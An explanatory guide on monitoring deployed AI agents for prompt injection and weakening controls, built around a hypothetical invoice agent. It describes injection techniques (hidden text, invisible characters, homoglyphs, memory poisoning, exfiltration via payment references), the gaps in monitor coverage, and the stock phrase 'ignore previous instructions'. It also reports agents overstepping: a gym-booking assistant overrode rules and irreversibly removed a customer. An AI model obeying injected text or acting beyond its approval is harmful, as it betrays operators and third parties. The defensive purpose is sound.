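# Monitoring deployed AI agents for exploitation and weakening controls, and deciding when to reassess the threats

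## What is being watched in a deployed AI agent, and why is one assessment before launch not enough?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, usually with its own credentials and often with a memory. An organisation that runs one normally begins with a threat assessment, a structured account of who could attack the system, by what route, with what effect and against which controls. A control is any safeguard that makes a threat less likely or less harmful, such as a filter or a permission limit. The organisation puts its controls in place, accepts the remaining (residual) risk and deploys the agent. It then monitors the agent, using its records to check whether someone is exploiting it, whether a control has weakened, and whether the assessment still describes the system in use.

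A hypothetical company uses an agent to process invoices. The agent does 10,000 runs a day, where a run is one task from start to finish. In each run, it reads a supplier's e-mail, looks up the purchase order and drafts a payment. An employee must approve any payment above 1,000 euros. Smaller payments go out without human review.

### The parts of an agent and where outside text gets in

The model reaches the mailbox only through a surrounding program, which the Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, calls a harness. The harness handles planning, tool use and the checking of outputs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the traffic between the model and the harness into eight stages. The harness receives a task, finds out which tools are available, and sends the model a prompt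 that combines the task, the tool list and any material from databases or memory. The model returns a plan for a tool call, which is a request to another program. The harness makes the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. They may repeat this many times before the model produces a final answer, and text from outside the company can enter the prompt each time.

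| Part | In the invoice agent | Can outsiders' text enter here? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step | Not directly, but text from the other parts reaches it in one stream |
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions | No, unless someone gains access to the configuration |
| Tools | Mailbox search, order lookup, payment drafting | Yes: the mailbox tool returns whatever suppliers wrote |
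| Retrieved data | Purchase orders, supplier file, attachments | Yes, wherever a supplier supplied the content |
| Memory | Notes that carry over from one run to the next | Yes, at second hand, when a note repeats a line from an e-mail |
| Credentials | The account under which the agent acts | No, but they set the limit on the harm |
| Human approval | A clerk, above 1,000 euros | Yes: the clerk may see only a summary based on the supplier's text |

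The last row is easy to overlook. An approval step is a barrier between the agent and the money, but if the clerk decides from a summary the agent wrote, anyone who shaped the summary also has some influence over the clerk.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text the agent reads, so that it acts for the attacker. The Record, a cyber security news site, gives a mild example. An employer uses a language model to screen job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader sees nothing odd, but the model receives the line with the rest of the page and may follow it. Similarly, a hidden line in the supplier's e-mail could tell the invoice agent to pay a different account.

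This weakness has no complete fix. Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers dealt with that by sending the command and the visitor's data separately. Language models do not separate instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Detectors, special training and labels around the data are attempts to add that separation on top of the model. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it.

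The NCSC considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully close this gap, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the agency's practical advice to reduce both the chance and the impact of an injection, and to reconsider using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. If the NCSC is right, a company that lets an agent read its suppliers' e-mail has accepted some risk of injection, whether or not it has documented that risk.

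### Three causes behind one log entry

Suppose the payment tool checks every draft against the company's file of supplier bank accounts and holds any draft that does not match. The log shows a held draft for 940 euros. There are at least three quite different explanations for that entry.

The supplier's e-mail may have contained a hidden instruction that the agent followed. This is exploitation, the deliberate use of a weakness to make the agent act against its operator or users. Alternatively, the supplier may have changed banks and properly notified the company, but the supplier file had stopped updating in October. The check would then hold legitimate payments and still allow payments to accounts that suppliers no longer use. This is control degradation, a loss of coverage or effectiveness over time, and it can continue for weeks before anyone loses money. The agent may instead have misread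 a digit in a scanned invoice, which is an ordinary malfunction.

The follow-up work depends on which explanation is correct. If the cause was an injection, the company has to search the day's other runs for the same text. If the file was out of date, it has to review the payments made since October. If the agent misread a digit, it has to find out how often the agent misreads scans. To tell which of these happened, the company needs the full text the agent read, the date the file was last updated and the original invoice, none of which is in the log entry.

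*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cyber security agency (CISA), uses the term "control incident" for significant actions that break the operator's policies or controls and that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. A footnote counts prompt injection as an instruction, so its effects fall outside the term. The document is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, though deployers may use it too. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so an invoice agent that paid the wrong accounts with no attacker involved might qualify. A control that weakened unnoticed would not qualify, at least until the agent did something. The closest term for that is "near-miss", an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

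A case from August 2026 shows how closely a malfunction can resemble an attack. An AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) attributed this behaviour to the agent reaching the user's goal in a way the user had not approved. The gym, though, would see in its records an outside program overriding its rules at another customer's expense.

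The causes also combine. A stale supplier file does little damage until an attacker gets hold of an account that should have left it.

### An assessment is a set of assumptions

A threat assessment consists mostly of assumptions about the system and its surroundings. In the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase procedure based on a guide by the security non-profit OWASP, analysts record assumptions about users and the operating environment in the first phase and about the behaviour of components in the second. In the fourth, they look for every place where the system trusts data or a control signal without verifying it.

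For the invoice agent, the list might include these assumptions: the supplier file is correct; the agent can read that file but not change it; the model is the version the company tested; clerks read what they approve; and nobody will bother to steal less than 1,000 euros at a time. Any of these can become false without anyone revisiting the assessment. The last was doubtful from the start, because ten false payments of 900 euros would cost the company 9,000 euros, affect only 0.1 per cent of a day's runs and never reach a clerk.

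The company uses monitoring to test such assumptions after launch. This works when a failed assumption leaves a trace. Configuration records show a change of model version, and tool calls show an attempt by the agent to write to the supplier file. But attackers' willingness to go after small sums leaves no trace in the company's records until the attacks begin, so the company has to learn about it from outside sources, such as other victims.

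A more thorough assessment before launch would help, but it can still miss rare faults. Suppose the company tries 1,000 realistic runs and sees no fault. That result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a fault in about 0.3 per cent of runs, or 30 faulty runs a day if the agent does 10,000 runs daily. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would escape the same test about nine times out of ten and then appear roughly once a day in service. These figures assume the favourable case, in which the test runs resemble the real ones. Attackers choose the inputs that work, so a random sample without faults gives no comparable bound on attacks.

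The system also changes after the test. Zhang and colleagues include "model drift" among their 14 categories of threat, which covers changes in the inputs, updates to the material the model retrieves, and shifts in configuration. They also argue that all substantial software has defects, so operators should expect security failures as part of running these systems. They propose monitoring similar to what companies already use on laptops and servers, where a team watches for signs of intrusion and responds. Theirs is a position paper that argues from this analogy and does not measure how much harm monitoring prevents.

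Attackers' abilities change too. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". They were writing to business leaders about AI and cyber risk in general, and they gave no data to support the claim, but their agencies see a good deal of what attackers do. If they are right, an assessment reviewed only once a year could be out of date for months before the next review.

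More people agree that monitoring matters than agree on how to do it. NIST calls monitoring after deployment a crucial practice. It held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. The resulting paper, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, sets out the gaps, barriers and open questions.

### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate, is the fullest official statement on the security of agents. The directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The Canadian Centre's July edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), has the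 same five categories of risk.

Privilege risks come from what the agent is allowed to do. If the invoice agent could edit the supplier file, it could make a false payment look valid. Design and configuration risks come from choices at set-up, such as checking a permission once at start-up and never again. Behaviour risks include both unintended shortcuts, such as the gym booking, and manipulation by an attacker, such as the injected e-mail. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks arise after an incident, when fragmented logs and opaque reasoning keep investigators from finding out which component caused a payment.

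These categories sort risks by their source, and a control can weaken over time in any of them. One of the agencies' invented scenarios involves an agent much like the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because the actions run under a trusted identity and the audit logs look legitimate. The control weakened without anyone removing it, because the permissions stayed the same while more and more came to depend on them.

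Another reason the agencies give for caution about tests before launch is that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that sends money fits that advice badly, even if a clerk checks payments above 1,000 euros, and a company that deploys one anyway needs the rest of the guidance even more. The agencies advise deploying agents in steps and recommend that organisations "continuously assess" them "against evolving threat models". They do not specify how often to reassess or which changes require a new assessment, so each organisation has to decide this for itself and usually records its decisions in a risk register.

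### One row of the risk register

A risk register is a table with one row for each threat. For false payments, the invoice company's row could look like this.

| Field | Entry | What the field does |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Text in a supplier's e-mail makes the agent draft a payment below 1,000 euros to an attacker's account | Describes who could do what, and by which route |
| Control | The payment tool holds any draft whose account is not in the supplier file | Identifies the safeguard that stands in the way |
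| Treatment | Reduce: update the file daily, and phone the supplier before adding an account; accept the rest | Records the decision about the risk and the work that follows from it |
| Owner | Marta Lind, head of accounts payable | Names the person answerable for completing that work |
| Target date | 31 January 2027 | Sets the day by which the work must be in place and checked |
| Signal | Drafts held each day for an account mismatch; normal range 5 to 15 | Gives a measurable quantity that is likely to move when something is wrong |
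| Reassessment trigger | The agent gains a tool or a new source of text, or a payment reaches an account outside the file | Fixes in advance what obliges the company to redo the assessment |

Most of these fields have counterparts in the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, which requires a named owner for every accepted or deferred risk and, for every accepted risk, a list of events that would reopen it. The exception is the signal, which has no column in MAESTRO's register of residual risks. MAESTRO lists means of detection in a separate register of mitigations. With the signal in the same row as the risk, the owner can see which number to watch.

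If the count of held drafts jumps to 60, Lind cannot tell from the number alone whether the cause is an attacker, a stale file or a run of bad scans, but she knows where to start looking. A count in the normal range is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because an attacker who first persuades a clerk to add a new account to the supplier file causes no mismatch. The phone call in the treatment is meant to catch that case, but the company may not be making that call before 31 January.

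## What has to be recorded before any signal can be read?

To find out why the count of held drafts has jumped, Marta Lind has to examine individual runs, which she can do only if the company saved the relevant material during them. Repeating a run is a poor substitute because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

### One invoice run, stage by stage

Take the 940-euro draft that the payment tool held, and follow it through the eight stages that Zhang and colleagues describe.

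At stage 1 the harness receives the task, in this example a standing instruction for the agent to process a new message. The company should save this text exactly as it arrived, and do the same with all outside text later in the run. Attackers can put invisible characters between the letters of a word to get it past a filter. If the company has kept the raw text, it can find these characters by comparing that text with a cleaned version.

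At stage 2 the harness requests a list of available tools. The company needs to record the full tool definitions because the model reads each tool's description as well as its name, so a changed description can change what the agent does.

At stage 3 the harness sends the model a prompt, often with material from databases or memory. For each retrieved document, such as the purchase order, the company should save an identifier, the source, the date and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if the text is edited. The company also needs a copy of the document, because the text can't be recovered from the hash. For memory, the company needs to log who wrote each note and which runs read it, because a false note may do its damage weeks after the run that stored it.

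At stage 4 the model proposes a tool call, and at stage 5 the harness carries it out. This run repeats those two stages three times, to fetch the e-mail, look up the order and draft the payment. Each pass needs its own entry with the arguments and the result. The supplier's e-mail enters the run as the result of the mailbox search. On the third pass the payment tool holds the draft, and the entry should include the decision to hold it, the rule behind that decision and the date of the supplier file. If it is now December and the file dates from 14 October, Lind already has a likely explanation for the hold.

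At stage 6 the harness assembles the final prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where outside text sits in it, because models are more likely to follow instructions near the end. Stage 7 is the model's final response and stage 8 is its delivery. Saving the response both as generated and as delivered lets the company check whether its filter for sensitive data removed anything. No clerk reviews a 940-euro payment, so the harness should write "approval not required" in the approval field instead of leaving it empty, which could also mean that something bypassed the approval.

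### The step record

Each of these steps becomes one log entry. The table combines the items Zhang and colleagues list with those in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an opinion piece by Goli (2026), an AI engineer at a bank.

| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run, step and time | Run 4821, step 5, 2 December, 14:02:31 | Which events belong together, and in what order? |
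| Human identity | Marta Lind, owner of the scheduled task | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Agent identity and permissions | invoice-agent-1; may draft payments, may not edit suppliers | Which account acted, and what could it do at that moment? |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, tool definitions | Did the behaviour change because the configuration changed? |
| Inputs | Message ID, sender, time of retrieval, hash, link to the full text | What had the agent read, and which other runs read it? |
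| Tool call | Draft payment, 940 euros, account, result | What did the agent attempt, and what happened? |
| Policy decision | Held; account rule, version 3; supplier file of 14 October | Did the control run, and on what information? |
| Approval | Not required below 1,000 euros | Did a person check, and what did that person see? |
| Output | Draft in the hold queue | What left the agent? |

The identity fields need care because, as Goli points out, shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make it hard to attribute an action. If the invoice agent logs in with the same account as a nightly accounting script, the bank's records will not show which of them acted.

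Goli also wants the record to show whether an input influenced a decision. A log can show that the supplier's e-mail was in the prompt before the agent drafted the payment, but not whether the e-mail caused the draft. To test that, an investigator would have to repeat the run several times with and without the suspicious passage, using the same versions of everything else. The version fields make this possible if the old model is still available.

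### Common field names are still unsettled

The harness, the gateway and the payment tool may come from different suppliers, so common field names would save the company a lot of translation between their records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software monitoring data, is developing such names for generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* divides a run into spans, each covering one operation. A span can include the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the data source, the model requested and the model that generated the response. The two models can differ. In the documentation's examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". A company that records only the requested model could therefore miss a change in the model it is actually using.

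The required and recommended fields for invoking an agent include neither a policy decision nor a human approval, so the company has to add fields for these to the invoice agent's records. System instructions and messages are recorded only if the company opts in, so a default installation can leave out the supplier's e-mail, which Lind most needs if she suspects an injection.

The field names are also still changing. OpenTelemetry gives the conventions the status "Development". The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes in five successive versions, which added tool definitions and retrieval steps and renamed the field for the model's provider. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. A query that uses an old field name may return nothing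 after an upgrade, so each entry should also include the version of the conventions.

Adopting the GenAI semantic conventions takes engineering work for every agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) lists the tasks: finding suitable places in the code to add instrumentation, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the output and maintaining the instrumentation as the framework changes. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

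### Three places to record from

A company can record an agent's activity inside the agent framework, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and identifies which of them a control in each position can check. The paper is about controls, but a logger's position also limits what it can record.

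| Position | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Tool name, arguments and session | Files or connections that a tool's code opens directly; programs that keep running after the call ends |
| Gateway | Full content of the tool calls that pass through it | Local tools that do not use the gateway; direct network connections |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections, by almost any route | Which tool or run was responsible; the content of requests; work done purely in memory |

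In theory, a simple gateway covers one of the 15 routes, the framework's own permission system covers five, and the operating system covers 13. Five routes are not covered by any combination of gateway and framework controls. One is a job that the agent gives the computer's scheduler to run later.

Toyoda and colleagues then tested 15 scripted actions, with no language model involved, and used a separate operating-system sensor to establish what had happened. A framework control combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included file writes and direct network connections. ActPlane, a control in the operating system, checked seven of those eight actions but missed every tool call because it had no hooks that covered them. The tests exercised only four of the 15 routes, so the rest of the comparison depends on the design analysis.

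For the invoice agent, the gateway or the payment tool is the natural place to start recording, since a payment is a tool call. Recording at the operating system would capture a connection to the payment server but not the account number. It becomes much more important if the agent can run code, for example to unpack attachments. Basic recording at that level has become easier. On 30 October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a tool that records request rates, errors and connections between services from Linux programs as they run, without changes to their source code.

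These options assume that the company controls the machine and the framework. If it rents a closed agent service, it may see only the inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues consider rigorous audit logging infeasible then, and they call on cloud providers to give customers a controlled view of the agent's inner steps.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An attacker who steers the agent can use whatever access the agent has. If the agent's account can delete log entries, the attacker could hide a line in an e-mail telling it to make a payment and delete the evidence. The harness, gateway and payment tool should therefore write to a separate store, through accounts that can add entries but cannot change or delete them. The agent's credentials should give no access to that store. The company also should not rely on the model's explanation of why a payment was allowed. Goli wants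 a separate policy layer to decide whether to allow each payment and to record the decision.

An add-only log can still contain false entries or omit true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events that the client sent with those that the analytics system received, since a difference may indicate loss or tampering. The invoice company can make an even better comparison by checking the log against its bank statement, which neither the agent nor the harness can edit. If the bank executed 9,800 payments and the log has 9,640, someone has to explain why 160 are missing from the log.

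Toyoda and colleagues check a control's own records instead of trusting them. Before each test, they send an action that the policy must deny, and they begin only after the control has blocked it and the denial has appeared in the log. They also use the operating-system sensor to check for any trace that a denied action happened anyway. The invoice company could copy the first step by sending a draft for a dummy account every morning.

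### Full records can leak data

The most useful log for an investigator is also the most sensitive. Invoice e-mails contain bank details, names, signatures and sometimes a sole trader's home address. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI travel agent that books a flight correctly while the logging system stores the whole request in plain text, including the card number and security code. The customer notices nothing, and anyone with access to the logs can read the card details.

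The reason to save less is that every copy is another place the data can leak from. Storage space is rarely a constraint. If each run calls the model six times, with 30 kilobytes of text each time, 10,000 runs a day produce about 1.8 gigabytes.

One workable arrangement is to keep the step records, with hashes and links, where the monitoring team can search them, and to keep the full text in an encrypted store with few readers and a deletion date. Zhang and colleagues would also monitor who opens the logs and what share of sensitive fields the system masks before saving them. Plain hashes do not protect bank account numbers, because someone can hash every plausible number and look for a match. A hash computed with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

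Deletion also means that Lind can no longer read the e-mail if an attack comes to light afterwards. If the supplier still has the original, she can hash it and find every run that read exactly the same text, but the search would miss a version with even one altered character.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) collects difficulties of this kind from practitioners and published work. Its three workshops had 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from the NIST AI Consortium. The literature review started with 23 papers and grew to 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme into six categories of monitoring.

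Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, for example whether drafts match invoices. Operational monitoring covers the infrastructure, such as whether the mailbox tool responds. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, which here includes what a clerk sees before approving. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws and internal rules. The sixth category, large-scale impacts, covers wide effects on people, and one company's invoice records are of little use for monitoring these.

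The review lists fragmented logging under operational monitoring. The mailbox provider, the harness, the payment tool and the bank each keep a separate log, and they may use different clocks and different names for the same payment. Attaching a run identifier to every tool call solves much of this problem, but the company cannot make its bank store the identifier. According to one paper in the review, communication delays also make it impossible to capture the state of all agents in a large distributed system at one instant.

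Privacy is also listed as a barrier. Timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help to identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing, and the law may forbid sharing activity logs without consent if they contain personal data. Participants also complained of a lack of trusted standards, poor visibility into other companies' applications, the cost of monitoring long agent tasks and a shortage of qualified staff. These opinions, taken from notes and published papers, establish that practitioners run into such problems, but not how often or how much harm follows.

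Participants also wanted to know how to set a baseline, the normal range of a signal, and how large a deviation should prompt action. The paper gives no numbers, and a borrowed figure would be of little use to the invoice company. The company has to derive its baseline of 5 to 15 held drafts a day from its own records, collected over enough ordinary days with the same model, prompt and tools.

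## Which signals suggest that someone is trying to exploit the agent?

The number of held drafts can rise for several reasons, so Lind also needs signals that attacks produce more often than faults do. Zhang and colleagues list in detail the ways of attacking a system built on a language model and match each to the records in which it would show up. They have not measured how well these signals work, and many need adapting to an agent as simple as this one. The six families below group the signals by the part of the agent's activity they come from.

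### Incoming text

An injected instruction usually reaches the model in something the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues look for phrases such as "ignore previous rules" and for marks that imitate the end of a document, which may lead the model to treat the text after them as an order from its operator. They also propose a classifier that labels each tool result as data or instruction. They argue that tools should return data, so an instruction in a result is a strong sign of an attack. This signal works for the purchase-order lookup but much less well for the mailbox, because people send e-mails to ask for things, and a supplier might normally write "please use our new account from January".

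Tool output that breaks its schema is a less ambiguous signal. A schema is the list of fields a tool should return, with the type and length of each. Suppose the order system's "delivered" field should contain yes or no, but it returns 300 characters of prose. Someone may have typed an instruction into it. The usual innocent cause is a software update that changed the field. An update would affect every order from then on, while an attacker's text would probably appear in only a few.

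To find hidden characters, the company can compare the raw text with a cleaned version, count the invisible characters, or divide the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model works with) by the number of characters. This ratio rises when invisible characters break a word into many small tokens. Invisible characters can also be harmless, since newsletters often contain them for layout and some languages need them for correct spelling. In a PDF, the company can compare the text a program extracts with the text a person would see on the page. These often differ in harmless scanned invoices, because scanner software adds an invisible text layer to make them searchable.

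Attackers combine these tricks. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page with 24 injection attempts aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. Some used white text on a white background, some replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, and others split a command across several parts of the page so that no single part looked suspicious.

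### Tool use

An injected instruction that has any effect will often make the invoice agent add a tool call to its usual three, change an argument or make the calls in a different order. The agent might search the whole mailbox for "bank details" instead of opening one message, or draft a payment before looking up the order. The company can list every sequence of calls from a normal month and flag runs whose sequence isn't on the list.

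Legitimate work also produces unusual sequences of actions. For example, a supplier may quote the wrong order number, and the agent then searches for the right one. A new model version may also plan its work differently, and that change will appear across many suppliers on the day of the upgrade.

An agent can also suddenly favor one tool because someone has changed the tool's description. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that some descriptions are deliberately misleading. If calls to one tool double overnight, the company should first check whether its description has been edited, and then search the e-mails.

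The company can also give the agent decoy tools that no legitimate task requires. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector based on this idea. The invoice agent could have a fake tool named "change supplier account" that only raises an alarm. A confused model might call it without any attacker, but this should be rare enough for someone to look at every case. Munirathinam has tested that the detector's code runs correctly, but has not yet included it in the main tests against attacks.

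### Data flow

An attacker who wants information has to get it out of the company, so the signal is that the agent reads something sensitive and then sends data to a destination it has not used before. Zhang and colleagues add earlier signs, such as unusually broad searches that return as many documents as possible, and outputs that repeat long passages of a document word for word.

The invoice agent can't send e-mail, but it can still leak data through the reference field of a bank transfer, which has room for 140 characters in a European SEPA transfer. An injected instruction could tell the agent to pay a small invoice and put another supplier's bank details in the reference. The company can therefore check that each reference contains the invoice or order number and little else. Legitimate payments can also have long or strange references, because some suppliers ask for them, and can go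 to new destinations, because the supplier is new.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest planting unique made-up strings in one customer's data and searching for them in other customers' outputs. The invoice company could adapt this by adding a fictional supplier to its records. If that supplier's account number appears in a payment reference, the agent or someone using the agent's account probably copied it there.

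### Identity and privilege

An attacker who steals the agent's key does not need to inject anything. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that keys are easier to steal when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly. After a theft, detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may raise no alarm until someone confirms that something is wrong.

The most obvious signals are a new permission that nobody requested and use of the agent's key from an unfamiliar network address. Moving the agent to another data centre also changes the address, so a better test for the invoice agent is to match every call at the payment tool with a run in the harness log. If a call under the agent's name has no matching run, either the log has lost an entry or something other than the harness is using the key.

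To interpret repeated denials, reviewers need to check which actions the agent attempted. If it tried the same forbidden action 400 times, someone probably changed a permission and forgot to update the agent. Ten different forbidden actions in ten minutes look more like someone trying to find out what the agent is allowed to do.

Someone can exploit an agent without triggering any denials, though. In one of the directorate's invented scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on the result. After an attacker compromises a connected scheduling component, the agent can still call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. In another scenario, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. The warning sign is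 that the insider didn't have that permission, which the company can see only if it records who requested each run.

### Memory and retrieval

An attacker who plants a false note in the agent's memory can influence later runs that contain no suspicious text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that stores a falsified patient record. Weeks later, a doctor asks about a dosage, and the agent reasons correctly from the false record and gives a dangerous answer. They would flag any write to memory from a process that has no legitimate reason to make one. Logging which runs read each note also lets investigators find a note that appears repeatedly in bad runs.

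Agents often summarise earlier text to save space. An instruction from early in a long run can remain in the summary after the original text is no longer in the prompt.

In retrieval, a document that ranks near the top for unrelated queries is suspicious, because an attacker may have written it to match as many searches as possible. The company's general purchasing terms might also rank this way, because they mention every kind of order. The date and author usually show which it is. Purchasing terms that have ranked highly for two years are a much smaller concern than a file that an unknown account added on Tuesday.

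### Resources

Some attackers want to run up costs or make the agent unavailable. They can send huge inputs, set an endless task or get the agent to call expensive tools repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting steps and tool calls per run, watching for repeated attempts at the same call, and limiting tokens, for example to 100,000 per request. They also compare the cost of serving each user with the number of tasks completed, since a heavy user who completes many tasks is less suspicious than one who completes none.

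A cost spike is weak evidence of an attack. Costs also rise when suppliers send more invoices at the end of the month, and the Australian Signals Directorate describes how a small planning flaw can make agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until they strain the system. But costs and call counts are easy to collect, and they sometimes reveal another kind of attack. If the invoice agent usually calls the model six times in a run and suddenly calls it 60 times, it may be trying to get around a refusal.

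### The same families in OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Shared names for risks and attack techniques help the company compare its alerts with other organisations' reports. OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 experts to develop its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks. It released the list in December 2025, and the current edition is labelled 2026. MITRE ATLAS (2026) is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE. The table refers to release 2026.07 of ATLAS.

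| Family | Signal in the invoice agent | OWASP, 2026 edition | Related ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Invoice contains text that a person cannot see | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection; LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| Tool use | Mailbox search that the task does not need | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Data flow | Another supplier's details in a payment reference | ASI01 and ASI02 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
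| Identity and privilege | Payment call with no matching run | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Valid Accounts; Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Memory and retrieval | Note about a new bank account, written during an ordinary run | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning; RAG Poisoning |
| Resources | 60 model calls in one run | No entry of its own; ASI02 and ASI08 Cascading Failures come closest | Denial of AI Service; Cost Harvesting |

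The match is loose because OWASP lists risks and ATLAS lists attackers' methods, while the families describe what the company can see. For example, OWASP puts hidden prompts that make an assistant leak data under ASI01, but the company might notice the leak before it finds the prompts.

Five OWASP entries are missing from the table. ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, matters most for this company because a clerk may approve a large payment based on a misleading summary. Evidence of this would be in the clerk's approvals and the original invoice. ASI04 covers supply-chain weaknesses, such as a doctored tool, and ASI05 covers unexpected code execution. ASI07 covers messages between agents, but this company has only one agent. ASI10 covers rogue agents.

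ATLAS also indicates how much evidence there is for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) explains the three levels that version 5.0.0 introduced. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. A company with little time could start with the realized techniques. MITRE keeps revising the catalogue, so the company should record the release number next to each technique in its risk register.

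### How common injected instructions are

Press reports in 2026, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, described instructions injected into live websites. That article draws on *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, in which Sewani, of the security company Forcepoint, reported examples his team had found while hunting for threats. The attackers' aims included financial fraud and the theft of access keys. These ten examples show that people are attempting such attacks, but not how often.

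*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) gives the best estimate of how common prompt injections are on the web. The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. More than half of the matches were false, often because the page was a tutorial or an article about prompt injection.

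Website operators had placed about 81 per cent of the confirmed cases on their own sites, often to confuse or turn away programs that copy content. Khodayari and colleagues also gathered cases from two search services for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. Only 13 of these were attempts to extract secrets, while 8,469 were attempts to make the model produce rubbish.

In a follow-up test, 13 models summarised 100 of the affected pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9 per cent of trials when they received plain text, but in only 1.1 per cent when they received the page's HTML. The HTML contains clues that a passage is hidden, and conversion to plain text removes them. An invoice agent whose mailbox tool strips the formatting from e-mails could have the same problem. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed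 it anyway, so a warning in the agent's output does not mean that the attack failed.

Eight pages in a million is a lower bound. The search could find only phrases on its list, so it missed most disguised or non-English instructions, and a site can show an injection to AI agents while hiding it from the crawler. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of cases, but injections may be more varied than this suggests, because a search for known phrases finds text that resembles them.

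Google scanned several versions of the same public archive and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from a very small base. Most of what it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual website authors, and it saw few of the advanced methods that researchers had published.

Unit 42's cases are more worrying for a company that makes payments, because four of the 12 aimed at an unauthorised purchase or transfer. In one, a web page told the agent to sign its user up for a paid plan. Unit 42 also found that visible plain text was the most common way to deliver an injection, at 38 per cent, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the injections they found were invisible to a human reader. The two teams collected their pages differently, but in both sets a filter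 that looks only for hidden text would miss some attacks.

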